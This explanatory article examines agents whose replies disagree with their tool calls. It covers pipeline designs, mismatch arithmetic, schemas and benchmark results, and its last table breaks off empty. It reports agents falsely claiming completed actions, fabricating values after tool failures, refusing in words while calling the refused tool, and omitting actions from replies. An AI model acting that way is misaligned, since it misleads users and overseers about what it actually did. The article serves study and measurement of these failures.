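# When a language model's reply disagrees with its tool call, and whether generating both in one structured output helps

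## How an agent produces a reply and a tool call, and the ways they can disagree

Companies build agents on large language models, which are programs that generate text. These agents answer customers in a chat window, talk on the telephone or steer a robot, and they also operate software on a person's behalf. An agent therefore produces both a reply, which the person reads or hears, and a tool call, which goes to other software. A tool call is a structured request that names a function (issue a refund, look up a booking) and supplies its arguments. The reply and the tool call can disagree. An agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way without requesting one, or refuse a request in its reply while making the tool call that carries it out. Here, a say-do mismatch means a disagreement between what the reply tells the user about an action and the tool calls the agent actually requested.

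A reply and a tool call can agree with each other and both be wrong, for example, if a user wants a reminder at 9 a.m. and both give the time as 9 p.m.

One proposed way to prevent a reply and a tool call from disagreeing is to have the model generate both in a single structured output, instead of having a separate component produce each. Whether that helps depends on which parts of the agent were producing them before.

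### From tokens to a tool call

A language model works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding software picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The software can take the most probable token each time, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, compares the two methods on the prompt "Once upon a time". The first continues with a young girl in a small village, while a random draw with loose settings continues with rivers that run backwards. When tokens are drawn at random, an agent given the same request twice can make a tool call one time and not the other. A pass is one uninterrupted run of this loop from one input.

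A tool call also consists of tokens. The developer first defines each tool by giving its name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Function calling*, explains that OpenAI's software inserts these definitions into the model's instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on. The model can then generate text that requests one of the tools. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, an article for the voice-agent company LiveKit, describes how three systems handle this text. The model generates the call in its model family's notation. The serving software, which hosts the model, recognises the notation, extracts the call from the token stream and places it in a separate field of the response. The developer's application reads that field and runs the function.

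The model doesn't run the tool itself. It produces a data structure that describes the call, and a separate program acts on it (Prakash, 2025, *Function calling using LLMs*). After running the function, the application sends the result back with the conversation so far, and the model begins a new pass, which may end in a reply or in further calls. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as everything the agent does between a user's message and handing back control. One turn can include several passes, and the agents tested in that paper could go through up to five rounds of tool use before replying. The model writes any text in the same pass as a call before the tool runs, so only text from a later pass can draw on the result.

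### Schemas and constrained decoding

Software that reads a model's output needs it in a predictable form. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields the output must have and the type of each. A schema for a reminder agent might require a text field "reply" and a field "action" with two permitted values, "create_reminder" and "none". Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) defines the new probability of a permitted token v as p(v)/Z, where p(v) is its original probability and Z is the total original probability of all permitted tokens. Every other token gets probability zero.

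Suppose the model is filling in "action" and, for simplicity, that each value is one token. If it gives 0.5 to "create_reminder", 0.3 to "none" and 0.2 to tool names that do not exist, then Z is 0.8. The two permitted values end up with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and the invented names with 0. But "none" is still permitted, even if the model has just written in "reply" that it will set a reminder. Both Le and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on the technique, state that the guarantee covers form, not meaning. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also lists exceptions to the guarantee of form: safety refusals, responses that hit the length limit, and fixed values that come back with different capital letters.

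### Four designs for one request

Separating words from actions is older than language models. Engineers used to build dialogue systems, for booking a restaurant or a train, from modules: an intent classifier sorted the user's sentence into a category, a dialogue manager tracked what the user wanted and chose the next step, and a response generator put that step into words. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) describes a similar design as the typical approach to combining tasks with small talk: a classifier selects the mode, and a dedicated module then writes the response. In *Can a Single Model Master Both Multi-turn Conversations and Tool Use?*, Acikgoz, Greer and colleagues (2025) instead trained a family of models, CoALM, to do both jobs. They had found that models specialised in tool calls did poorly at completing a booking conversation, while dialogue systems did poorly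 with unfamiliar tools. They fine-tuned Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 311,583 examples, of which 82,236 followed a fixed sequence: user message, thought, action, tool result, second thought, response. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of booking dialogues, the 8-billion model's success score was 51.6, against 19.9 for an ordinary Llama of that size. At 70 billion the gain nearly disappeared (69.4 against 67.6). These scores measure whether tasks were completed, not whether the replies matched the calls. CoALM is one model but still needs two passes, because the tool's result comes between the action and the response.

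Today's agents follow several designs. To compare them, suppose that on 1 October 2026 a user writes "Remind me at 9 tomorrow" to an agent with a tool named create_reminder.

**Decoupled pipeline.** One component writes the reply and another selects the tool. The reply model outputs the sentence "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow." A tool classifier, working from the same message, outputs this:

```json
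{"tool": "create_reminder", "time": "2026-10-02T09:00"}
```

How much each component sees of the other's output varies widely. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) proposes handing tool selection to a small model, partly for speed and cost and partly because tool descriptions in the main model's prompt can interfere with its conversation. The application runs the selected function and adds the result to the query, so the main model has the result when it writes its reply. But the small model never receives the main model's replies, so if an earlier reply contained a promise, the small model has to select functions without any record of it.

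*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter coupling between reply and action in Airbnb's support assistant. A large model chooses the tools, the actions and any handover to human staff, and a smaller model writes the reply from a typed record of those choices. The smaller model cannot start actions, and checks after generation enforce that the reply refers only to tools and sources in the record. Airbnb's engineers replaced an earlier system in which one model did everything, partly because wrong actions and unsupported wording appeared in the same generation, which made it hard to tell whether the decision or the phrasing had failed.

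Voice agents can use the same split. In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), a speech model emits a special token when a request needs a tool, passes the transcript to a second model that makes the call, and stays silent until the call is complete.

**Native tool calling.** Here the developer uses the model provider's own interface. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows a response that contains a text block followed by a tool-use block. Adapted to the reminder and shortened, it looks like this:

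```json
[
  {"type": "text",
   "text": "I'll set that reminder for 9 tomorrow."},
  {"type": "tool_use",
   "name": "create_reminder",
   "input": {"time": "2026-10-02T09:00"}}
]
```

The model generates the reply and then the tool call in one pass, and the serving software sorts them into separate fields, so having two fields doesn't mean that two components produced them. An experiment that compares "structured output" with "tool calling" may therefore be comparing two formats of a single pass, and its result would provide little evidence about the effect of splitting the work between components.

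Native tool calling allows a model to return a reply and a call together but does not require both. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How can I ensure every LLM reply includes exactly one message*, a developer using GPT-4.1 reported that some responses contained a call without a message and others a message without a call. According to OpenAI, the model may call zero, one or several functions by default. A setting can force at least one call.

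**Single-pass structured output.** The developer defines one format with room for both the reply and the action, and the model fills it in:

```json
{
  "reply": "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow.",
  "action": {"name": "create_reminder",
             "time": "2026-10-02T09:00"}
}
```

The provider's interface treats all of this as ordinary output, so the developer's application has to read the action field and run the function itself. The order of the fields matters because each token depends on the tokens before it, so whichever of "reply" and "action" comes first can affect the other. Developers can get this order wrong by accident. For example, Anthropic's software keeps the schema's order but moves optional fields after required ones, so an optional "action" field will come after a required "reply" even if the developer put it first.

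Some JSON formats deliberately prevent a model from producing a reply and a tool call together. dottxt's *Agent output*, a guide to structured generation, recommends a schema with two branches, a tool call and a final answer, and requires the model to fill exactly one. The model then can't promise an action and omit the call for it in the same object. In a later pass, though, it can still give a final answer that reports an action no tool call performed.

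**Interleaved stream.** Speech and calls alternate in one continuous output, and software acts on each call while the rest is still on its way. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShell*, built such a system for a four-legged robot. Each call is an XML tag whose name is the function and whose attributes are the arguments. In that notation, the reminder could come out as follows:

```xml
Sure, nine o'clock tomorrow.
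<create_reminder time="2026-10-02T09:00"/>
Anything else?
```

A parser reads the stream as the model generates it and forwards every complete tag to a scheduler. The scheduler runs actions for the same part of the robot one after another and actions for different parts in parallel, so the robot can talk while it turns its head.

Newer speech models generate tool calls alongside speech. *DuplexSLA* (2026) presents a model that listens while it speaks. The model generates audio and a text channel for actions together, on a shared timeline of 160-millisecond steps. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) also builds tool calling into a single speech model. According to Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, functions run in the background by default while the model keeps talking. A caller can therefore hear about the reminder before the reminder tool returns a result.

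### Kinds of mismatch

Each of these designs can produce a reply and a tool call that do not match. The table shows an example of each main kind of mismatch, all for the same request.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored promise | The agent has a tool that would keep the promise and does not call it | "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow", with create_reminder available and no call |
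| False action claim | The reply reports an action as done, and no tool call performed it | "Done, your reminder is set", with no call |
| Empty commitment | The reply promises a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out | "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow", from an agent with no scheduler |
| Refuse-then-execute | The reply refuses or objects, and a call does the refused thing | "I'm not able to set reminders", with a call to create_reminder |
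| Unmentioned action | A call does something that the reply leaves out | "Your reminder is set", with a second call that deletes an older reminder |
| Differing details | Reply and call concern the same action but give different particulars | "I'll remind you at 9 in the morning", with a call for 21:00 |

The same sentence can be an unanchored promise or an empty commitment, depending on the agent's configuration. Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways for a commitment to be empty. The agent may have no tool for the action, as when an agent without email promises to email a summary. The action may be due when the agent will not be running and cannot schedule anything. Or the action may belong to someone else, as when an agent that cannot pass work to colleagues says "a colleague will call you back". They exclude remarks that only resemble promises, such as "let me check that" followed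 by a call in the same turn. They also do not count it as a failure when the agent mainly asks for something it needs first, such as the time.

Their test for an anchored promise checks only whether the agent called one of the right tools during the turn, not whether the call's arguments match the wording of the promise. A promise to set a morning reminder would pass even if the agent set it for the evening. A reply of "Done, reminder set" with a matching call would also pass, even though a model that generates both in a single pass writes "Done" before the tool has run.

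Refuse-then-execute is usually measured more loosely than its name suggests, since the refusal and the tool call need not appear in the same message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, give the example of a model that cites data-protection rules to a user while calling tools that query and export clinical data. However, they score the refusal from the first message after all tool calls have ended, and skip earlier messages that mix refusal language with calls. They therefore count a forbidden call in one pass and a refusal in a later one. They also count a call as soon as the model requests it, even if a safeguard then blocks it.

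Disagreement is hardest to define when the reply leaves out an action the agent took. Users don't need to be told that the agent looked up the current time before setting a reminder, but most would want to know if it deleted a reminder. Anyone counting these cases has to judge what the user ought to know.

If the model requests the right call but the call fails, perhaps because the reminder service is down, that is not one of the disagreements above. "I'll set that reminder" matched the call when the model generated it. As Anthropic describes the procedure, the application returns the error message to the model, marked as a failure, and the model can tell the user about it in its next pass. A mismatch arises only if the next reply reports success despite the error, which is a false action claim because no call set the reminder.

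A call can also get lost before it reaches any tool. Wilson describes serving software that has no parser for a model's notation, so it leaves the call in the ordinary text. The application receives no request and runs nothing, and a voice agent may read the markup aloud to the customer. In a log of executed tools, this looks the same as an unanchored promise, even though the model did generate the call.

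## Why separate generation allows disagreement, and what a single pass can guarantee

A request like "Remind me at 9" leaves an agent some choice. It can promise a reminder straight away, or ask whether the user means morning or evening. Let r be the chance that the reply commits to setting the reminder, and a the chance that the agent requests the create_reminder call. In the simplest decoupled pipeline, the reply component and the tool component receive the same context, but neither receives the other's output. The two outcomes are then independent given that context. A mismatch is either a promise without a call or a call without a promise, so the two chances add up:

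mismatch = r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)

If r and a are both 0.9, each component produces the reminder nine times in ten, but if they are independent they disagree on 0.09 + 0.09, or 18%, of requests. (These values and the error rates that follow are illustrative, not measured.) For these values, the mismatch could not exceed 20% however the components were related, so independence is close to the worst case.

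The mismatch rate depends heavily on how certain each component's output is. If r and a are both 0.99, the rate is 2%, and if both are 0.5, it is 50%. A pipeline can therefore produce few mismatches on clear requests but many on ambiguous ones.

Machine translation researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to generate all the words of a sentence at once. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of translating "Thank you" into German. "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" are both correct, but a system that picks each word separately can also produce "Danke Dank". *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) lists repeated words, omissions and incoherence among the errors that result from choosing words separately.

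### Conditioning the action on the reply

When one model generates the reply and then the action, the reply is part of its input by the time it reaches the action. The chain rule of probability describes this:

P(reply, action) = P(reply) × P(action | reply)

Let e1 be the chance that the model omits a call its reply has promised, and e0 the chance that it adds a call its reply has not announced. Then:

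mismatch = r·e1 + (1 − r)·e0

With r still at 0.9, e1 at 0.02 and e0 at 0.01, the mismatch is 1.9%.

The formula doesn't require e1 and e0 to be small. A model that ignored its own reply would omit the call 10% of the time after a promise and add it 90% of the time without one, which brings the mismatch back to 18%. *The Acknowledgment-Action Gap*, a tianpan.co article for developers, says the acknowledgment and the action come from the same pass but are "bound by nothing". It is right that a single pass doesn't guarantee agreement, but it understates the influence of earlier tokens on later ones.

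Separate components can also condition on each other's output. Suppose a classifier reads the finished reply and decides whether it contains a commitment that needs a call. If it misses 5% of commitments and adds a false call to 2% of the other replies, the mismatch rate is 4.7%. Alternatively, a first component could decide whether to set the reminder and send its decision to a reply model and a tool model, which run in parallel without receiving each other's output. If the reply follows the decision 98% of the time and the tool call follows it 99% of the time, they disagree in 3.0% of cases.

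| Arrangement | Calculation | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Reply and call drawn independently | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 18% |
| One pass, reply and then action | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 | 1.9% |
| Separate classifier that reads the finished reply | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 | 4.7% |
| Two components that follow one shared decision | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 | 3.0% |

Conditioning one output on the other makes the reply and the tool call agree, and generating both in a single pass is one way to do this. A classifier with error rates of 2% and 1% would match the single pass exactly. Airbnb's support assistant conditions in the opposite direction, with a smaller model writing the reply from a record of the chosen actions.

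### Other sources of disagreement in a pipeline

So far, both components have favored the same choice, but they can also favor opposite ones. If the reply component is 99% likely to promise a reminder and the tool component is 1% likely to set one, they disagree 98% of the time, almost entirely because of a systematic difference between them rather than chance.

One such difference is in their input. In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) point out that many older dialogue systems did not consider the whole conversation at each turn. Later modules relied on the first module's summary of what the user wanted, so an omission in that summary affected every later step. Timing can have a similar effect in voice agents. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) describes an agent in which a separate "Thinker" starts reasoning and requesting tools while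 the caller is still speaking. New speech reaches the Thinker only on its next run. If a caller says "Remind me at 9, no, 10", a run that began before the correction could request a reminder for 9 while the reply mentions 10.

Instructions also affect whether a model calls a tool, even when they look like mere formatting. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) tested the parts of the text surrounding a user's request to Qwen3-8B and measured the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call. The format template alone made a call likely, and removing it nearly eliminated the tendency. With the template and role instructions but no tool descriptions, the probability was still 0.95 for neutral requests, against 0.41 for requests that asked for analysis. Two components built on the same model could therefore have very different values of *a* just because a developer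 wrote their prompts separately.

Training components separately can also make them disagree. In the pipelines that Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe, engineers trained the language-understanding module on intent labels, the dialogue manager on labelled dialogue acts, and the response generator on example responses. Each module could do well on its own data without learning to produce output consistent with the others.

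Even models trained for general use differ in how readily they call a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared whether each model needed a tool with whether it called one. The two differed in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases, depending on the model, and in 30.8% to 41.8% of cases from TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. These figures compare calls with needs, so they are not rates of say-do mismatch. They suggest that aligning two components' thresholds would be difficult, because the same model could call tools too often in one subject and too rarely in another.

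Finally, the data can change after one component reads it and before the other does. A user might add a 9 o'clock reminder on a phone after the reply component has checked the list. The reply then says a reminder will be added, but the tool component finds one already there and does nothing. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes for agents that manage computer infrastructure. Models that always went ahead made an unsafe change in 41.7% of decisions, though that rate depends on how many hazards the researchers built into the scenarios. A single pass uses one snapshot, so two readings can't disagree, but the snapshot can still be out of date when the software runs the call. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking the relevant conditions when the change is written.

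Developers have reasons to accept these risks. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) moves tool selection into its own model step because a single structured output makes the model understand the query, choose tools, follow a format and write a response at once. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that separate planners make an agent's path from speech to action easier to inspect but add interfaces.

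### Why deterministic decoding does not help much

If random sampling causes mismatches, one remedy is greedy decoding (temperature zero), which always picks the most probable token. If we treat the promise and the call as single choices, and both components give the reminder a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding selects the reminder in both and eliminates the 18% chance of a mismatch.

Suppose the reply component promises an action with probability 0.6 and the tool component makes the matching call with probability 0.4. If the two sample independently, they disagree 52% of the time. With greedy decoding, the reply always promises the action and the tool component never makes the call, so they disagree every time. Greedy decoding removes mismatches caused by random sampling, but any mismatch caused by differences in the components' contexts, prompts, training or thresholds remains and recurs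 every time the same input is run.

Greedy decoding doesn't fully remove the role of chance either. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then differs slightly, which can alter the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding in five batch arrangements. Four gave the same output, but in the fifth, a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at token 58.

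*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often this happens. In a small Qwen model, moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, or 0.19%. All 62 came from the 4.3% of steps where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart, so the first was at most about 5% more probable than the second. Rerunning the prompts one at a time changed nothing, which rules out ordinary variation between runs. Higher numerical precision eliminated the changes in this test but used roughly twice the memory and computation.

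An agent's choice between "create_reminder" and "none" could be one of those near-ties. A changed token in one component of a pipeline has no effect on the other, whereas in a single pass the action is generated after the reply and depends on it, so the two can at least change together.

### Field order

A developer who uses a single-pass schema has to choose an order for its fields. The fullest version for the reminder agent has three fields:

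```json
{
  "decision": "set_reminder",
  "reply": "I'll remind you at 9 tomorrow.",
  "action": {"name": "create_reminder",
             "time": "2026-10-02T09:00"}
}
```

The "decision" field is a short label from a fixed list such as "set_reminder", "ask_time" and "decline". A developer can leave this field out and start with either of the other two fields.

| Order | What later fields can depend on | How a mismatch can still arise |
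|---|---|---|
| Reply, action | The action can depend on the full wording of the reply | The model omits or alters a promised call |
| Action, reply | The reply can depend on the tool's name and arguments | The reply leaves out or misdescribes the call |
| Decision, reply, action | Both can depend on the decision, and the action also on the reply | The reply or the action departs from the decision |

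If the model generates the action first, the chance of a mismatch has the same form, a·f1 + (1 − a)·f0, where a is the chance that the model requests a call, f1 is the chance that the reply fails to announce a requested call, and f0 is the chance that it promises a call the model has not requested. Neither order is better on arithmetic alone, but putting the action first has a practical advantage. Suppose the user wants a reminder every second Tuesday and the tool accepts only a single date. A model that writes its reply first may promise something it then can't express in the call, while a model that fills in the arguments first can describe what it has actually requested. Writing the reply first can get it to the user sooner.

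Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used the action-first order in SimpleTOD, a dialogue system built on the language model GPT-2. SimpleTOD first generated a summary of the user's wishes, which software used to search a database. It then generated the actions, and then the response, each with all the earlier parts as input. On the MultiWOZ booking dialogues, its success rate, which measures how often the system gave users what they asked for, was 9.7 points above the previous best system's. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the order.

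Experiments on other tasks show how much an earlier field can change a later one. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three models about affordable housing, with and without a request to explain their choice. When the models chose first and explained afterwards, their choices matched the ones they made without explaining in 96.4% of cases for Qwen, 79.4% for Phi and 98.6% for Gemma. When they explained first, the figures fell to 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7%.

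Whether changing the order improves the choice depends on the task. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning method lost its benefit when the prompt required the conclusion first, because the model had committed to an answer before generating the reasoning for it. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) found the reverse in a task about vouchers, where the model scored 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the reasoning first, with nothing else changed. These experiments support the claim that order matters, but none of them compared replies with tool calls, so they don't establish which order gives the fewest mismatches between the two.

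An early decision field gives the reply and the action something to agree on, but if the model picks the wrong label, it will probably write a reply and an action that both fit that label. Some reasoning before the label may help, but Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead.

Field names also have an effect, because they are part of the model's output. Le replaced the neutral field name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step and changed nothing else in the format. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one Qwen model's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while one Llama model's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. A name such as "action_promised_in_reply" might reduce omitted tool calls, but developers would have to test it on the model they use.

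Developers can now usually rely on fields being generated in the order they specify. OpenAI follows the order of the schema, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced the same for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Anthropic's interface can reorder optional fields, but marking every field as required prevents this.

### What a schema can and cannot enforce

A schema can guarantee agreement between fields if their permitted values are fixed. For example, a developer could allow only two kinds of output, one in which "decision" must be "set_reminder" and a time is required, and another in which "decision" must be "none" and there is no time field. Constrained decoding then prevents the model from choosing "set_reminder" without giving a time, and the application can build the tool call directly from these fields.

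The reply is harder to control because it is free text, so the second alternative would still accept a promise alongside a decision of "none". A developer could restrict replies to a fixed list, one for each decision, but the conversation would be less natural. SimpleTOD offers a partial solution by generating responses with placeholders that software could fill in from the structured data. A reminder agent could generate "I'll remind you at [time]" and let the application copy the time from the action. The reply and the call then can't give different times, but the model could still promise a reminder without requesting a call.

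A valid tool call can contradict itself. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports an agent whose task was to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The email body stated that the handbook was attached, but the tool call contained no attachment, even though the model generated both parts of the call together.

Valid output can also contain a wrong order or booking. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders, with and without an enforced schema. With enforcement, every output was valid. The strongest model's output matched the correct order in 81.3% of cases, slightly below its 83.0% without enforcement, a difference that could be due to chance. The weakest model was right in 2.0% of cases and accepted an order it should have stopped in 41.7%. Li's strict scoring counts one wrong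 detail as a failure, but some of the errors were serious. Given "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", one model accepted the fries with cheese sauce.

In some setups a schema makes matters worse by blocking the token that begins a tool call, as *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) found with one open model.

### Agreement and correctness

The model that accepted the cheese sauce might well have told the customer that fries with cheese sauce were on the way, in which case its reply would have matched its action and both would have been wrong.

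If the right response is always to promise the reminder and set it, the earlier numbers show how conditioning can turn disagreements into consistent errors.

| Outcome | Independent components | Action conditioned on reply |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and call (correct) | 81% | 88.2% |
| Neither promise nor call | 1% | 9.9% |
| Promise without a call | 9% | 1.8% |
| Call without a promise | 9% | 0.1% |

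Agreement rises from 82% to 98.1%. But the agent sets the reminder slightly less often, in 88.3% of cases instead of 90%, because it now tends to omit the call when it has failed to promise a reminder.

Conditioning still helps users by reducing the share who wait for a reminder that doesn't exist from 9% with independent components to 1.8%. Users who receive no promise know that they have to ask again. And if both fields contain 9 p.m. when the user meant the morning, the user can notice the mistake in the reply.

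However, conditioning removes most of the disagreements that would alert the developer to an error. Software that compares the reply with the call would flag 18% of the independent outputs, and every flagged output would contain an error. It would flag only 1.9% of the conditioned outputs and miss the 9.9% in which the agent did nothing and its reply was consistent with that. To find those, the developer has to compare the output with the user's request.

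Conditioning can also carry an error into later turns. tianpan.co gives a hypothetical example of a travel agent that tells a user it has held a seat on the 8 a.m. flight when it hasn't. Three turns later, it moves on to hotels because the seat is supposedly already held. This can happen because the false statement is now part of the conversation, and the model's later output tends to be consistent with it.

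### When the reply comes before the result

A reply generated in the same pass as the tool call can truthfully announce an attempt ("I'll set that reminder now") but not a result ("Your reminder is set"), because the tool hasn't run yet. This is true even if the call comes before the reply in the output, because the model then has the call's arguments but still no result.

When setting a reminder, an agent may only need to announce the attempt, provided it follows up if the call fails. Many other tasks need a second pass. Until the tool returns the list, an agent asked "What reminders do I have tomorrow?" can say only that it will look. Gong and colleagues told their four-legged robot to walk into a bottle and check with its camera whether the bottle had fallen over. The model could not reliably report the result before the walk, so their system returns each observation to the model for further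 reasoning.

An action can take effect even when the agent receives an error or a timeout, a problem studied in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). Retrying may then create a second reminder, and reporting failure may be wrong. The paper proposes checking whether the intended change is already in place before retrying.

A second pass lets the model report the tool's result accurately but does not guarantee that it will. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure as a failure. Agents reported marked failures honestly. For unmarked failures, adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure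 state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth.

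## Benchmark tests of promises and completion claims with no tool call behind them

Researchers have to know which promises an agent could have kept before they can count the ones it failed to act on. Tang and colleagues base this distinction on speech-act theory, which treats utterances such as promises and orders as actions. In the philosopher John Searle's account, a promise is defective if the speaker can't do the thing promised, so an empty commitment is defective from the moment the agent makes it.

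### When an agent can keep a promise

Tang and colleagues describe a commitment by who owes the action, to whom, what the action is, what triggers it, when it is due and what would cancel it. A commitment is feasible if the agent can carry out the action when the trigger occurs and within the time allowed. That depends on the agent's tools and on whether its runtime lets it act after the turn ends, schedule later actions, remember things between conversations, and hand work to people. A feasible commitment is anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn. Researchers can check both conditions from a single turn and the agent's configuration, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps the commitment.

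Each response gets one of eight labels. Three are failures: a false action claim, an empty commitment and an unanchored promise. Three are good outcomes, in which the agent anchors its promise, finishes the task at once, or honestly declines something it can't do. Declining a task the agent could have done counts as over-refusal, which needs tracking because an agent that declined everything would never break a promise. The last label, "other", covers the remaining responses, mostly clarifying questions.

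The benchmark has 293 requests: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering a fact for next time. The researchers took 140 of them from collections of voice commands and customer-support messages and wrote the other 153 from templates. They also searched two large collections of chatbot conversations, but no request from either passed their review, because people mostly ask chatbots for text rather than later action.

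The tests covered four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3), all with native tool calling. Each model answered every request in five tool setups, both as a general assistant and as a support agent for a utility company, and both with and without a short paragraph of facts about its runtime. This produced 23,440 responses. The failure rates below are for the general assistant without that paragraph.

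| Setup | Tools | Responses that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | Clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus scheduled tasks and reminders | 14.8% |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus reading and writing saved notes | 28.8% |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus tickets and escalation to staff | 23.7% |

With no tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral. They varied even more by type of request. Counting both roles, the models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something and 18.8% of requests to monitor something. Requests written from templates failed about twice as often as voice commands (51.7% against 26.2%), largely because the templates supplied nearly all of the memory requests.

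The 45.9% rate is therefore for requests that invite a promise, and is weak evidence about ordinary chat. Tang and colleagues also sampled 49,368 replies from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They ran their checker on every reply with wording typical of promises or completion claims, and on a random 1,994 of the rest, and estimated 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. When people reviewed 49 of the flagged cases, they confirmed only 7, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Many of the rejected cases were promises inside a story or an email that the user had asked for.

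### Promises made with the right tool available

An empty commitment is a promise that the agent's runtime can't carry out. If an agent has no scheduler, no tool call can make "I'll remind you at 9" true, and generating the reply and the call in one output wouldn't add a scheduler. Even when the agent had a scheduler, most failures were empty commitments, because the models kept promising to remember things or send emails, which a scheduler can't do.

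The benchmark's closest measure of disagreement between reply and tool call is the rate of unanchored promises, where the model makes a feasible promise and has the tool for it but doesn't call it. In the scheduler setup, the models omitted the call for 16.4% of the feasible commitments that needed one. More than half of these omissions were in replies such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?", where the model was waiting for information it needed. Without those replies, the rate is 7.6%, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 11.8%. The rate was 8.6% in the memory setup and 2.3% in the ticket setup.

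These are shares of commitments, not of responses. In the scheduler setup, only about a third of responses contained a commitment, and about a third of those commitments were empty, so unanchored promises probably appeared in one or two responses out of a hundred.

False action claims can also be disagreements between reply and call. In the memory setup, models told the user in 10.4% of responses that a preference had been saved when they had not called the tool that saves it. Llama called the tool in 62.8% of responses and made such claims in only 2.0%. The other three models called it in fewer than 20% of responses and made false claims in 10.9% to 15.7%. But Llama failed in half of its responses when it had no tools, so it was not especially careful in general. It seems to agree to most requests, which is fine when it has a tool to carry them out.

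In all of these tests, one model generated both the reply and the tool calls, and the turn ended at the first message without a call. Models that failed to back up a promise wrote something like "I'll remind you at 9" and ended the turn without setting the reminder. Using one model for both was therefore not enough to prevent a mismatch. The benchmark didn't test a separate tool selector, so it can't show whether one would have done better or worse.

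Tang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol separately. With no tools and nothing stated about its runtime, it failed in 4.4% of responses and honestly declined in 81.6%. The checker found no false action claims in any of its 5,860 responses. With a scheduler, it anchored its answer in 34.8% of responses and often asked a question first. It left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. They conclude that every model still makes some promises without the enabling call. The scheduler results support this only weakly, because the interval around GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.2% runs from 0% to 4.0%, and Gemma left no promises unanchored once clarifying replies were excluded.

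GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every response as the judge, including its own. It ran with a small amount of reasoning and at a different sampling temperature from the open-weight models, which ran with reasoning switched off. The gap between 45.9% and 4.4% is probably too large for these differences to explain, but the exact figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain than the others.

### What three fixes change

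Tang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce failures. The simplest adds the paragraph of runtime facts, such as "You run only when the user sends a message", to the model's instructions. The second, a "capability card", goes further and instructs the model to call the scheduling tool immediately, never promise a later action it has not scheduled, and admit when no tool can do what the user wants. In the third, which they call detect and rewrite, a checker reads each finished reply and sends any failure back to the same model to reword. The table shows the change from each fix in percentage points, pooled over the four open-weight models.

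| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Unanchored promises, scheduler | Over-refusal, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
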